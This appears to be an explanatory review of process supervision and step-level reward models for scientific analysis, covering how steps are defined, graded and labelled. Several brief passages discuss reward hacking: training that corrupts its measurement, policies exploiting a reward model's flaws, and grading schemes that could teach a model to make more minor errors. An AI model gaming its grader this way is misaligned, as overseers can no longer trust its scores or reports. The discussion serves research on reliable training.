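# Process Supervision for Scientific Analysis: Training Language Models with Step-Level Feedback

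## What process supervision is and why it is proposed for scientific analysis

Process supervision is a method for training a language model, or for choosing among its outputs, that grades each intermediate step of the model's reasoning. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer. Researchers developed both methods on mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check, and have only recently applied process supervision to science. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) applies it to predictions about what happens in a cell when a gene is turned down, *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) applies it to questions from biology, chemistry, physics and earth science, and *BioPRM* (2026) extends it to the written protocols of biological experiments.

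A language model is a program that continues a text one word or fragment at a time. On hard problems, developers usually have the model write out its working before it answers. The working for a school problem is a few lines of algebra, while the analysis of a dataset may run to pages of code, the code's output, and remarks on what the output means. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the first line to the final answer, and a *step* is whatever unit of the trajectory receives its own grade.

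In training by reward, the model produces a trajectory, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring trajectories become more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The score can come from a comparison with an answer key or from a *reward model*, a second language model trained to grade. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to predict, after each step, whether the work so far is right. Either can be useful without further training of the policy, for example by scoring a hundred sampled trajectories and keeping the best one.

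*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, and x = 14. Suppose a model forgets to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and answers 7. Outcome supervision would only mark the answer as wrong, while process supervision would mark the set-up as right and the expansion of the bracket as wrong.

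### Why grade the steps

The most direct reason for process supervision is that a step grade shows where an attempt failed. A reward model trained only on final answers must infer which step caused the failure, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Lightman and colleagues point out that this is worst on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere and another "wrong" grade adds little information. Longer analyses make it worse, because a forty-step analysis with one bad step gets the same zero as one with forty bad steps.

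Step-level grading also avoids rewarding right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example, picked for being especially bad, from a model trained on final answers alone. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It computed six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. Because the answer is right, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the false statement.

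This sort of luck is fairly rare in arithmetic, because a wrong step usually produces a wrong number. It is much more likely when a question has only two possible answers. Chan and colleagues work with questions such as whether turning down the gene ABCF1 in HepG2 cells, a line of liver cancer cells, affects the expression of another gene, ARCN1. A "yes" can be correct even if the chain of molecular events given to explain it is wrong. They suggest that a correct answer with an invented but plausible pathway is more dangerous than a plain mistake, since researchers may spend laboratory time on the pathway. That seems right for anyone who wants to know the mechanism, but less pressing for someone who only wants the prediction.

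The remaining reason for process supervision is that nobody can check some results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought (2022), observe that people often trust a result because of how it came about. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and deployment plan were well understood. Archaeologists accept a date for the first stone tools because they can follow the reasoning from magnetic minerals to the age of the sediment. Nobody has similar earlier results to compare with in either case. The same is usually true of a new scientific finding, because a study would be unnecessary if the answer were already known.

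Process supervision can require more expertise than outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues note that an engineer can optimise a computer chip's layout by measuring power consumption and area, whereas grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge of chip layout. Their rule of thumb is to supervise outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to supervise the process elsewhere. The scientific experiments so far give the third reason little direct support, because both Chan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used questions with known answers and relied on those answers to label the steps.

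### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Suppose a biologist has measurements from several thousand single cells and wants to know whether turning down gene A changes the activity of gene B. She has to decide which cells really had gene A turned down, discard damaged cells, correct for how thoroughly the machine read each cell, choose untreated cells for comparison, run a statistical test, and interpret the result in light of how many other tests she ran. If she chooses the wrong comparison cells, her conclusion will be unreliable even if she does the other five steps perfectly.

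If each of the *N* steps in an analysis is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* steps are right with probability *p^N*. At 90% per step, a six-step analysis is entirely right 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. For the whole analysis to be right 90% of the time, each step must be right with probability 0.9^(1/6), or about 98.3%. This requires cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1.7%, a nearly sixfold reduction.

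The same formula shows why small gains per step matter. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free trajectory falls below one half at the 7th step; at 99%, it falls below one half at the 69th, and at 99.9%, at the 693rd. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that an improvement that looks negligible on a single step can compound into a large increase in the length of task that a model completes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from the same observation and breaks tasks into the smallest possible pieces. This helps only if the smaller pieces are reliable enough to offset the increase in their number.

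A trajectory can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, which matters for the choice of supervision. Suppose, for illustration, that on a yes-or-no question this happens in half of the trajectories with a wrong step. Then 53% of the attempts reach the right answer through sound steps, and another 23% reach it by luck. Outcome supervision rewards both groups, so roughly three in ten of the trajectories it rewards contain an error.

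Multiplying the per-step rates to get 53% does not require errors to be independent if the 90% is the chance of getting a step right when every earlier step was right. If the 90% is instead an average over all steps in all trajectories, other results are possible. With six steps and a 10% error rate at each, the share of error-free trajectories could range from 40%, if every error falls in a different trajectory, to 90%, if all the errors fall in the same tenth of trajectories. Real models' errors tend to cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that past errors in a model's output raised the chance of later ones, an effect it calls self-conditioning. For a given average error rate, such clustering leaves more trajectories error-free than the simple product predicts, but puts more errors in the others.

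Correcting errors also changes the calculation. Suppose a model corrects a share *r* of its errors before they spread, so that each step ends up right with probability 0.9 + 0.1*r*. If *r* is one half, the chance that a step is right rises to 95%, and the chance that all six are right rises to 74%. Reaching 90% over six steps requires an *r* of about 83%. But rereading can also introduce errors. If the model corrects half of its errors but breaks 5% of the steps it had right, the chance that a step is right is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%. Over six steps that gives 55%, barely above the 53% without rereading.

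*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, finds that self-correction without an outside signal does not reliably improve a model's accuracy and can lower it. Noticing an error also does not predict fixing it. In one comparison the survey reports, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model corrected only 16.7%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so these rates may well have changed.

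To study errors in longer runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six systems in which several models work together. The error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no model acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such systems recover, and the annotations rely on a language model's judgment. Still, a grader of individual steps might catch such errors. Training on step grades aims to raise *p*, and a PRM that reads each step as it appears could supply the outside signal that unaided self-correction lacks.

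### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun's "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", published in April 2022, was mainly concerned with safety. They argue that nobody can write down a complete measure of what people want from a system over the long term, so developers train on a proxy, such as users' ratings. The proxy does not fully separate good results from results that only look good. As systems become more capable, more optimisation goes into raising the score, and they warn that training will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier than doing the work. In their view, a system rewarded for steps that people understand and endorse has no outcome measure to corrupt. Ought credited this argument mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. The approach is now also called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), according to an update to *Thoughts on process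 based supervision*.

Process supervision was linked to science from the start, as Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant for reading scientific papers. The post's worked example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The steps are to clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and synthesise the rest. Such a review has no known correct answer to score against. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) then tried the approach on clinical trials. They split a question into smaller ones, looked for the part that failed, rewrote it and ran the full procedure again. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a trial rose from 25% to 65% on held-out papers. This is process supervision in a looser sense than usual, because the developers corrected the procedure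 by hand and did not train the model on step grades. They also had the correct answers throughout.

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they believed to be the first experiments framed in these terms, using school word problems. They found similar final-answer error rates under process and outcome supervision. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, the first large set of step labels, with about 800,000 human judgements on 75,000 solutions. They used harder problems and far more labels than Uesato and colleagues, and found a clear advantage for process supervision.

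The safety argument weakens somewhat when a process reward model (PRM) replaces the people who were supposed to endorse the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on a PRM's scores can exploit the PRM's flaws without reasoning any better. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the written steps need not represent how the network reached its answer, so a grade on the text is at best indirect evidence about the reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that, by any single measure, end-to-end training on outcomes can almost always do better, which gives developers a continuing incentive to return to it.

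### How a scientific analysis differs from a mathematics problem

A reader can refute an algebra step such as 5x = 6x − 7 using only the line before it, but few steps in a data analysis can be judged this way. For example, an analyst might discard every cell in which more than 10% of the readings come from mitochondria, because a high mitochondrial share is a common sign of damage. In heart tissue, this cut-off could remove most of the healthy muscle cells, which are full of mitochondria. To grade the step, one needs to know which tissue the cells came from and something about that tissue, and preferably to have the data. The code will run whether or not the cut-off suits the tissue. Mistakes that spoil the result without causing an error message are called *silent errors*, and a grader who checks only the logic will miss many of them.

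Models that use tools can fail in additional ways. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong inputs (units, formats, parameters), and misreading or ignoring a correct output. Errors in facts from outside the text can be just as hard to notice. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a citation pairs a paper's title with a plausible but incorrect identifier, an error nobody can detect without looking up the identifier.

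Uesato and colleagues expected results from mathematics to transfer imperfectly because a bad step in mathematics usually ruins the answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards sound steps. Outcome supervision loses much of this benefit where an analysis can score well despite bad steps. This makes step grades more valuable in science than in mathematics, but also harder to obtain.

Finally, a scientific question may allow several defensible methods. A mathematics problem can also be solved in different ways, but they lead to the same answer. Two competent biologists can analyse the same cells and report different numbers because one estimated the average effect over all treated cells and the other estimated the effect only in cells where gene A's activity actually fell. The exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate is its *estimand*. Until it has been specified, a grader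 who marks a step "incorrect" may only mean that they would have done it differently. Even the iron-supplement procedure requires judging whether a study's risk of bias is low enough for the reader to accept, and readers will differ. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that once a model acts with tools, the correctness of a single action is no longer clear-cut and researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome, which means that step labels made this way still depend on the final answer.

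## Dividing an analysis into steps and deciding what each is graded for

Someone has to choose where each step of a written analysis begins and ends, and what "correct" means for it. This is easy in school algebra, where each line usually contains one inference. It is harder in a data analysis, where most lines may involve no judgement but a single one can spoil the result.

### Lines, tool calls and decision points

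The simplest unit is a line of text. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line, so that a program could separate the steps. Other models place line breaks according to stylistic habit. For *PROCESSBENCH* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and had experts look for the first error in each. Splitting the solutions at blank lines left some in fragments too short to make a complete point and others in long paragraphs that combined several inferences. So they removed the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a method for shortening models' reasoning, cuts the text into pieces of roughly equal length, which can separate a calculation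 from its result.

Dividing an analysis into small units produces many grades that carry little information. An analyst who discards cells with a high mitochondrial share might write code that loads the table, computes the share, sets the cut-off, drops the cells, counts the remainder and saves it. Only the cut-off needs judgement, so a line-by-line grader returns five easy passes and one grade that matters. Averaging the grades makes a mistake harder to see, because one wrong choice in a sixty-line analysis leaves an average of 98%, whereas one wrong choice among six leaves 83%. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that grading every line breaks up code that a grader needs to read together.

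If the units are too large, a single grade has to cover both good and bad work. The extreme case is one grade for the whole attempt. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions written by Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% were correct. A single grade based on the final answer would have rewarded those wrong steps and penalised those correct ones. The 49.9% figure depends on how the judge treated sound-looking steps built on an earlier mistake.

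When a model works with tools, a natural step to grade is the tool call together with its output. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built a PRM for data analysis that treats the model's reasoning, its code and the code's output as one step. A grader needs the output because faulty code can look fine, but the output can also mislead. In one of their cases, a model had to draw a map of proposed roads with a 5.5 km risk zone around them. The code ran and reported that it had saved the image, but the image did not show the risk zone. A general-purpose PRM marked the step as correct. A grader would have had to open the image to catch the error.

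A tool call can still bundle several choices, since one script may filter the cells, correct for sequencing depth and run the statistical test. The 129 simulated problems in *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which come from genetics and neighbouring fields, each have between 3 and 13 *decision points*, with a median of 6. A decision point is a place in an analysis where a plausible wrong choice changes the final answer.

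Decision points fit scientific judgement best, partly because they leave out choices that make no difference. If cut-offs of 8%, 10% and 12% all lead to the same conclusion, nobody needs to grade the analyst's choice among them. Grading decision points does require knowing where they are. Li and Ho could list them because they simulated the data and checked that plausible wrong choices gave clearly different answers, but nobody has such a list for a new dataset.

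A decision point may also be missing from the text. If an analyst never thinks of comparing two ancestry groups, there is no statement about it for a grader to mark wrong. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count missing conditions and justifications as errors, which covers omissions in principle, but the annotators still have to notice them. Treating each tool call and its output as one step is therefore a reasonable compromise for now, because software can find where the step begins and ends, and the step is usually large enough to contain a decision.

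### What a grade can mean

A grade of "correct" can mean that a step is true, that it follows from earlier steps, that it helps to reach the answer, or that the model carried it out correctly. Papers on step grading often leave the intended meaning unclear. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found the field's terms so inconsistent that they proposed their own set, which overlaps with these four meanings but divides them somewhat differently.

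Whether a step is true is separate from whether it follows from earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier use the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives his year of death as 1955, the statement contradicts the information supplied. If the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement doesn't follow from them. A step can also follow correctly from a false premise. Lee and Hockenmaier define factual errors only by reference to the question and any documents supplied with it, which is too narrow for science. For example, a mitochondrial cut-off can be wrong because of a fact about heart muscle that isn't in the question.

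A step may also rely on something that no earlier step established, such as "we add 42 to 16" when nobody has said where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as a separate failure, because the step may still be true and even deducible. They also note that annotators disagree about which obvious steps a writer may skip.

Graders can judge whether a step helps by checking whether it belongs to a known solution, or by estimating how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. *Stepwise Penalization* measures how much each step raises the model's estimated probability of the known answer, and gives credit only for increases beyond the previous best. A true statement that merely repeats the question gets no credit, but a measure of this kind can reward a false statement that leads to the right answer. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, the claim that "there are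 2 days in a day" might score well because it led to the right number of masks.

Execution is the easiest of the four to check. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or rerunning a tool call, rather than judging whether a step looks plausible. These checks are reliable because they are narrow. They can confirm that the model computed an average correctly, but not that it should have computed one.

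A grader trained to answer one of these questions may do badly at another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores, without running experiments of their own, and found that graders' skill at spotting contradictions with the given information was only weakly related to their skill at spotting bad inferences. Among reward models built from the same starting model, those trained to predict the chance of reaching the right answer were also worse at finding errors than those trained on correctness labels. The scores come mostly from mathematics and common-sense questions, so the size of the gap in scientific work is unknown.

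The right grading criteria may also depend on the step. *FaithMed* (2026), a method for training models on medical questions, grades the opening step on how it frames the question, search steps on how well they gather evidence, and steps that use evidence on how they appraise and apply it. This seems more sensible than grading every step the same way, but someone has to write criteria for each kind of work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that this can be hard. It tested splitting the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, with several sources of reward, and none of the combinations helped. Even a plausible signal for linear algebra differed greatly from one for logical inference. Because both the splitting and the rewards varied, the results do not show which caused the failure.

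Zhao and colleagues define three grades for a step that uses a tool, one each for the choice of tool, the correctness of the call and the use of the result. But the dataset stores only a single label of 1 or 0 for each step. They assign it largely by checking whether attempts continued from that step reach the right answer. A model trained on these labels can learn that a step is bad, but not which of the three things went wrong.

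### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues labelled each solution only up to its first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision an advantage beyond locating the first mistake. Stopping there also kept the labelling effort similar for both methods, because without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

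The more general reason is that grades become ambiguous after an error. In the fraction problem, the model failed to double the 7, wrote 5x = 6x − 7 and concluded that x = 7. That conclusion follows from the previous line by correct subtraction, but it is false and does not help solve the problem. Two careful annotators could reasonably give it opposite labels. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because of cases like this.

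The convention was still in use in 2026. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write it as a probability for the position of the first error. If a PRM gives step *t* a probability *r_t* of being correct, then the probability that the first error is at step *j* is

*r₁* × *r₂* × … × *r_{j−1}* × (1 − *r_j*).

Suppose a PRM gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The probability that the first error occurs at step 1 is then 10%, at step 2 18% and at step 3 50%, which leaves 22% for no error at all. Training raises the probability of the position the annotator marked. Steps after that position don't affect its probability, so the PRM learns nothing from them.

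Ending the labels at the first error loses little on a five-line algebra problem, but it could lose a lot on a long analysis. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error came at a median of 18% of the way through, so about four fifths of a typical run would go unlabeled. Some of that work may not depend on the error. A biologist who picks the wrong comparison cells can still correct properly for the number of tests she ran. Annotators could keep this information by grading later steps as if the earlier results were right, but the labels would then show only whether a step follows and whether the model carried it out correctly, not whether the result is true.

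### Carrier risk after a negative test

These grades can diverge widely, as in one of Li and Ho's problems about an invented disease gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. Carriers are healthy, so people take a screening test to find out whether they are carriers, but the test misses some. The task is to estimate how likely a person who tests negative is to be a carrier (the *residual risk*) and how likely that person is to conceive an affected child with a partner drawn from a given list.

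The analysis has three stages. The analyst first decides which raw measurements indicate a carrier, excluding stretches of DNA that merely resemble the relevant deletion. She then calibrates the test, using control samples to estimate how often it detects true carriers. Finally, she calculates the risk, averaging over the full list of partners and not just those who took the test. The main mistake to avoid in calibration is pooling the controls from all ancestry groups, which hides the test's poor detection of the deletion in one group. Li and Ho give the correct answers as 0.0396 for the residual risk in that group and 0.00277 for the risk of an affected child.

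The following numbers are simpler than theirs and purely illustrative. Let the carrier frequency in the group be *c* = 0.10, and suppose the test never gives a false positive. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of carriers it detects. The residual risk is

*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)].

The true sensitivity in this group is 0.65. Among 1,000 people there are 100 carriers, of whom the test finds 65 and misses 35. The 900 non-carriers all test negative, so the residual risk after a negative test is 35/935, or 0.037. If only one in eleven of the carriers among the controls comes from this group, and the test detects 98% of the others, the pooled sensitivity is 0.95. Using that figure, the analyst expects the test to miss only 5 carriers and calculates a residual risk of 5/905, or 0.0055.

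The analyst applies the formula correctly in both cases, but the pooled figure understates the risk almost sevenfold. If the partner also has a 0.10 chance of being a carrier, and a child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease, the risk of an affected child is about 1 in 1,100. The pooled analysis gives about 1 in 7,200.

An outcome grade would show only that the pooled analysis is wrong. Li and Ho grade this way, passing an attempt only if every requested quantity is right, and they acknowledge that an attempt that fails late gets the same score as one that fails immediately. Step grades give more information, but what they show depends on the question. The table assumes that the analyst never goes back to split the controls by ancestry.

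| Step in the pooled analysis | True? | Follows? | Helps? | Carried out correctly? | Label under the first-error convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which measurements indicate a carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Pool the controls and take 0.95 as this group's sensitivity | No | No | No | Yes | Incorrect |
| Apply the formula and get 0.0055 | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Combine with the partner's risk and get 0.00014 | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |

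A grader that only checks execution would pass every step, because the code runs and the arithmetic is right. A grader that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones would isolate the mistake, but only if it accounted for the fact that a test that catches 95% of carriers overall may not catch 95% in every group. To do that, it would need the control data, or at least a reason to suspect a difference between groups. A grader that checks whether each line is true would also mark the last two steps wrong, although the analyst only needs to correct the number she put into them.

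Zhao and colleagues' three grades would present a different difficulty. The analyst chose a suitable tool, since a few lines of code can estimate a sensitivity. One grader might say she called it wrongly because she did not group the controls by ancestry. Another might say the call was fine but she misused the result by applying an overall average to one group. Both would store a 0, so the single label hides their disagreement. That does not matter much here, but it would matter more to someone trying to tell the model what to do differently.

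The example also understates the pooled analysis's error by holding the carrier frequency fixed. In practice, the analyst might estimate it from the 6.5% of people in the group who test positive. Dividing by 0.65 gives the correct 10%, but dividing by 0.95 gives 6.8%. The calculated residual risk then falls to 0.0037, about a tenth of its true value. One wrong decision has made two of the formula's inputs wrong, and a grader who marks each affected number would count it twice.

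### Exploratory steps

Analysts who work with unfamiliar data try things that fail. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, a model tried to read a column called "dataset" that didn't exist and got an error. Such an error is often the quickest way to learn what the file contains. Qiu and colleagues found that general-purpose PRMs often gave steps like this low scores, even in attempts that reached the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier describe the same problem in long written reasoning, where a mistake gets a low score even if the model corrects it in the next sentence.

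Zhao and colleagues' labelling rule includes this penalty, because it automatically counts failed code and empty searches as incorrect. The rule therefore marks some good work as wrong, such as when a geneticist searches for earlier reports of a variant and finds none, since that absence is part of her evidence.

Qiu and colleagues address this by using three grades instead of two. A sound step that advances the analysis gets 1, an error that the analysis cannot recover from gets 0, and a minor error that produces useful feedback gets 0.5. Four sound steps and one wrong column name then average 0.9, rather than the 0.8 they would get if every error scored 0. In their own comparison, adding the 0.5 grade raised accuracy on a set of data-analysis questions by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. But if a system adds up the step scores instead of averaging them, each of these minor errors raises the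 total by 0.5, and a policy trained on that total could learn to make more of them.

Lightman and colleagues also had a third label, "neutral", but they used it for ambiguous steps, those that were subtly misleading or were technically valid but a poor idea. This let them decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong.

Neither scheme clearly covers a check that runs properly and finds nothing. Suppose the analyst in the carrier example first compares the test's sensitivity between two laboratories, finds no difference, then compares ancestry groups and finds a large one. The laboratory comparison was good practice, because a difference there would have changed the answer just as much. It contains no error, so it does not fit the description of a 0.5. It also does not obviously advance the solution, so a grader scoring progress towards the right answer could easily give it no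 credit.

A fairer grade would depend on whether the check was worth running given what the analyst knew at the time. *FaithMed* comes close to this by grouping steps that models took with similar evidence available and rewarding a step for meeting the criteria better than the others in its group. The laboratory comparison would then be graded against other steps an analyst might have taken before she knew about the ancestry gap. It would still score well only if the criteria gave credit for ruling things out.

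## Where step labels come from

Once developers have defined what a step is and what its grade means, they need a way to assign the grades. The grades can come from people, a program that checks where each step leads, a second language model, or the software that runs the code. Each source makes its own kind of mistake, and a PRM trained on the labels learns those mistakes too.

### Human annotators

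Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to label PRM800K and changed the procedure early on. At first, annotators graded several candidate next steps and could write their own if all the candidates were wrong. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good step. Many candidates were nearly identical, and solutions often got stuck in reasonable remarks that made no progress. This phase yielded about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. For the rest, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators read each one until they reached the first wrong step.

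This second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote many solutions to every problem, and a program compared their final answers with the answer key. The current PRM then ranked the solutions with wrong answers, and annotators labelled the ones it rated highest. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to improve it. Lightman and colleagues tested a similar selection rule in a smaller experiment, with a large PRM supplying the labels instead of annotators. They estimated that the rule was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable in that experiment and did not help.

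Annotators first had to grade 30 test problems on which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could join. Each later round included another 10 to 20 test problems, and the team removed annotators whose performance fell too low. The annotators produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions in all. About a quarter were not used for training because they served as quality control or the annotator could not complete the task.

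The 75% threshold shows that even careful people disagree about steps in mathematics. Some of this disagreement may come from the annotators' instructions. The paper describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, but the instructions define a neutral step as correct and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress, so the "positive" label mixes correctness with usefulness.

The annotators could also see the correct final answer, which a scientist often lacks, but not a worked solution. They were shown the answer because it sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The answer key also determined which solutions they labelled. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, so PRM800K can contain relatively few examples of a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

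The main drawback of human labels is their cost. If each label took 20 seconds, a million would take about 5,600 hours. A step in a data analysis can take much longer to judge than a line of algebra, and a geneticist's time is expensive.

### Rollouts

A *rollout* is a continuation sampled from a partial trajectory to see whether it reaches the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts to label steps without annotators. They gave a language model, the *completer*, a problem and a solution up to the step in question, and had it finish the solution several times. If *K* is the number of continuations, the step's score is

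*P* = (number of continuations that reach the known answer) / *K*,

and the step counts as correct if *P* is at least some threshold γ. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations and accepted a step if any one of them succeeded. They also tried using *P* itself as a "soft" label, which made no substantial difference to the resulting PRM.

The method makes very large datasets practical. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, and they describe their dataset as four times the size of PRM800K. To check the labels, they graded 160 steps from school word problems by hand. With four continuations from their largest completer, 86% of the automatic labels matched their own, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Agreement fell when they sampled more continuations, probably because each extra attempt gives a wrong step another chance to be labelled correct.

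The completer's training data also included the problems it was labelling. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the problems that the 160 steps came from, its labels matched theirs much less closely. This suggests that such labels would be less reliable in science, where the interesting questions are not in any model's training data.

Rollouts can mislabel a step in three main ways. The completer may guess the answer after a worthless step, repair a wrong step, or fail to finish from a sound one. If a worthless step leaves the completer guessing at random on a yes-or-no question, each continuation is right half the time, and the chance that at least four of eight are right is 163/256, or about 64%. The table gives the chance of passing under three thresholds. The guess rate for the open number and the success rates for sound steps are assumptions.

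| Step being labelled | Chance that one continuation is right | Passes if any of 8 is right | Passes if at least 4 are right | Passes if at least 7 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, yes-or-no question | 50% | 99.6% | 64% | 3.5% |
| Worthless, four options | 25% | 90% | 11% | 0.04% |
| Worthless, open number | 0.1% | 0.8% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Sound, easy problem | 80% | Almost always | 99% | 50% |
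| Sound, hard problem | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0.01% |

More continuations would not fix the yes-or-no case, because a threshold of one half equals the success rate of guessing. With 64 continuations, a worthless step would still pass about 55% of the time. Requiring seven successes out of eight rejects most steps that would pass by guessing, but it also rejects half of the sound steps on easy problems and nearly all of them on hard ones.

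A wrong step can pass because the completer corrects it, even when the answer is too hard to guess. In the fraction problem, a completer that receives the wrong line 5x = 6x − 7 may reread the line before it, expand the bracket again and answer 14. If it does this in one continuation out of ten, the wrong line has a 57% chance of passing when a single success is enough. With a better completer, fewer sound steps fail, but more wrong steps can pass because it repairs more mistakes.

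Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried every threshold from one success in eight to seven in eight. Their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success. The table suggests that this works in mathematics because answers are hard to guess and completers often fail from a sound step. The same rule would pass almost every step on yes-or-no questions. Chan and colleagues' questions about gene knockdown are yes-or-no, which is one reason to combine several unreliable labels for them.

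Zhang and colleagues' more basic objection is that rollouts measure the wrong thing. *P* estimates how likely a particular completer is to succeed after a step, but whether the step is correct is already settled when the model writes it. The estimate can help decide which attempt to continue, but it is a poor guide to where the mistake is.

Rollouts also take a lot of computing time once steps use tools. If each step of an analysis makes one tool call, labelling all *T* steps with *K* continuations per step takes *K* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2 further calls. For five steps and eight continuations, that is 80 calls, or 160 minutes if each call takes two minutes. A forty-step analysis would need 6,240 calls and 208 hours, though many calls could run at the same time.

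### Language-model judges, and how the sources compare

A language model can also grade each step directly, given the problem, the solution and instructions for spotting errors. This takes far less computing than finishing every partial solution eight times, and it does not strictly require a known answer. However, the model can only catch errors it can recognise.

Zhang and colleagues compared judges, rollouts and human annotators by training a PRM on labels from each. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of solutions in which experts marked the first error. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A PRM that passes everything therefore scores zero. The last column gives accuracy under *best-of-8 selection*, in which the PRM picks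 one of eight sampled solutions and only the final answer counts.

| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, school word problems | F1, hardest competition problems | Average F1, four problem sets | Accuracy, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

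Rollouts did best on the easy problems and much worse on the hard ones. On the hardest set, the PRM trained on rollout labels found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and passed only 54% of sound ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95% of the sound solutions but found the error in just 22% of the flawed ones, so this kind of judge tends to be lenient.

Rollouts and the judge can be compared directly because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, whose solutions came from a different model. PRM800K also follows the same first-error convention as ProcessBench, which may have helped the human labels. Still, there were fewer human-labelled examples, and the advantage of human labels extended to problems harder than any that people had labelled.

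The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are about one percentage point. None of the three PRMs beat taking the most common answer among the eight, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 selection, which rewards a PRM for accepting a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. When they checked solutions with right answers by hand, many had faulty steps, especially on harder problems.

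ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. In Zhang and colleagues' results, pooled over all 521, a PRM trained on Wang, Li and colleagues' rollout labels found the error in about 4% of them, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 33%. This is probably the most worrying result about rollout labels for anyone who wants to catch scientific work that looks sound but contains a bad step.

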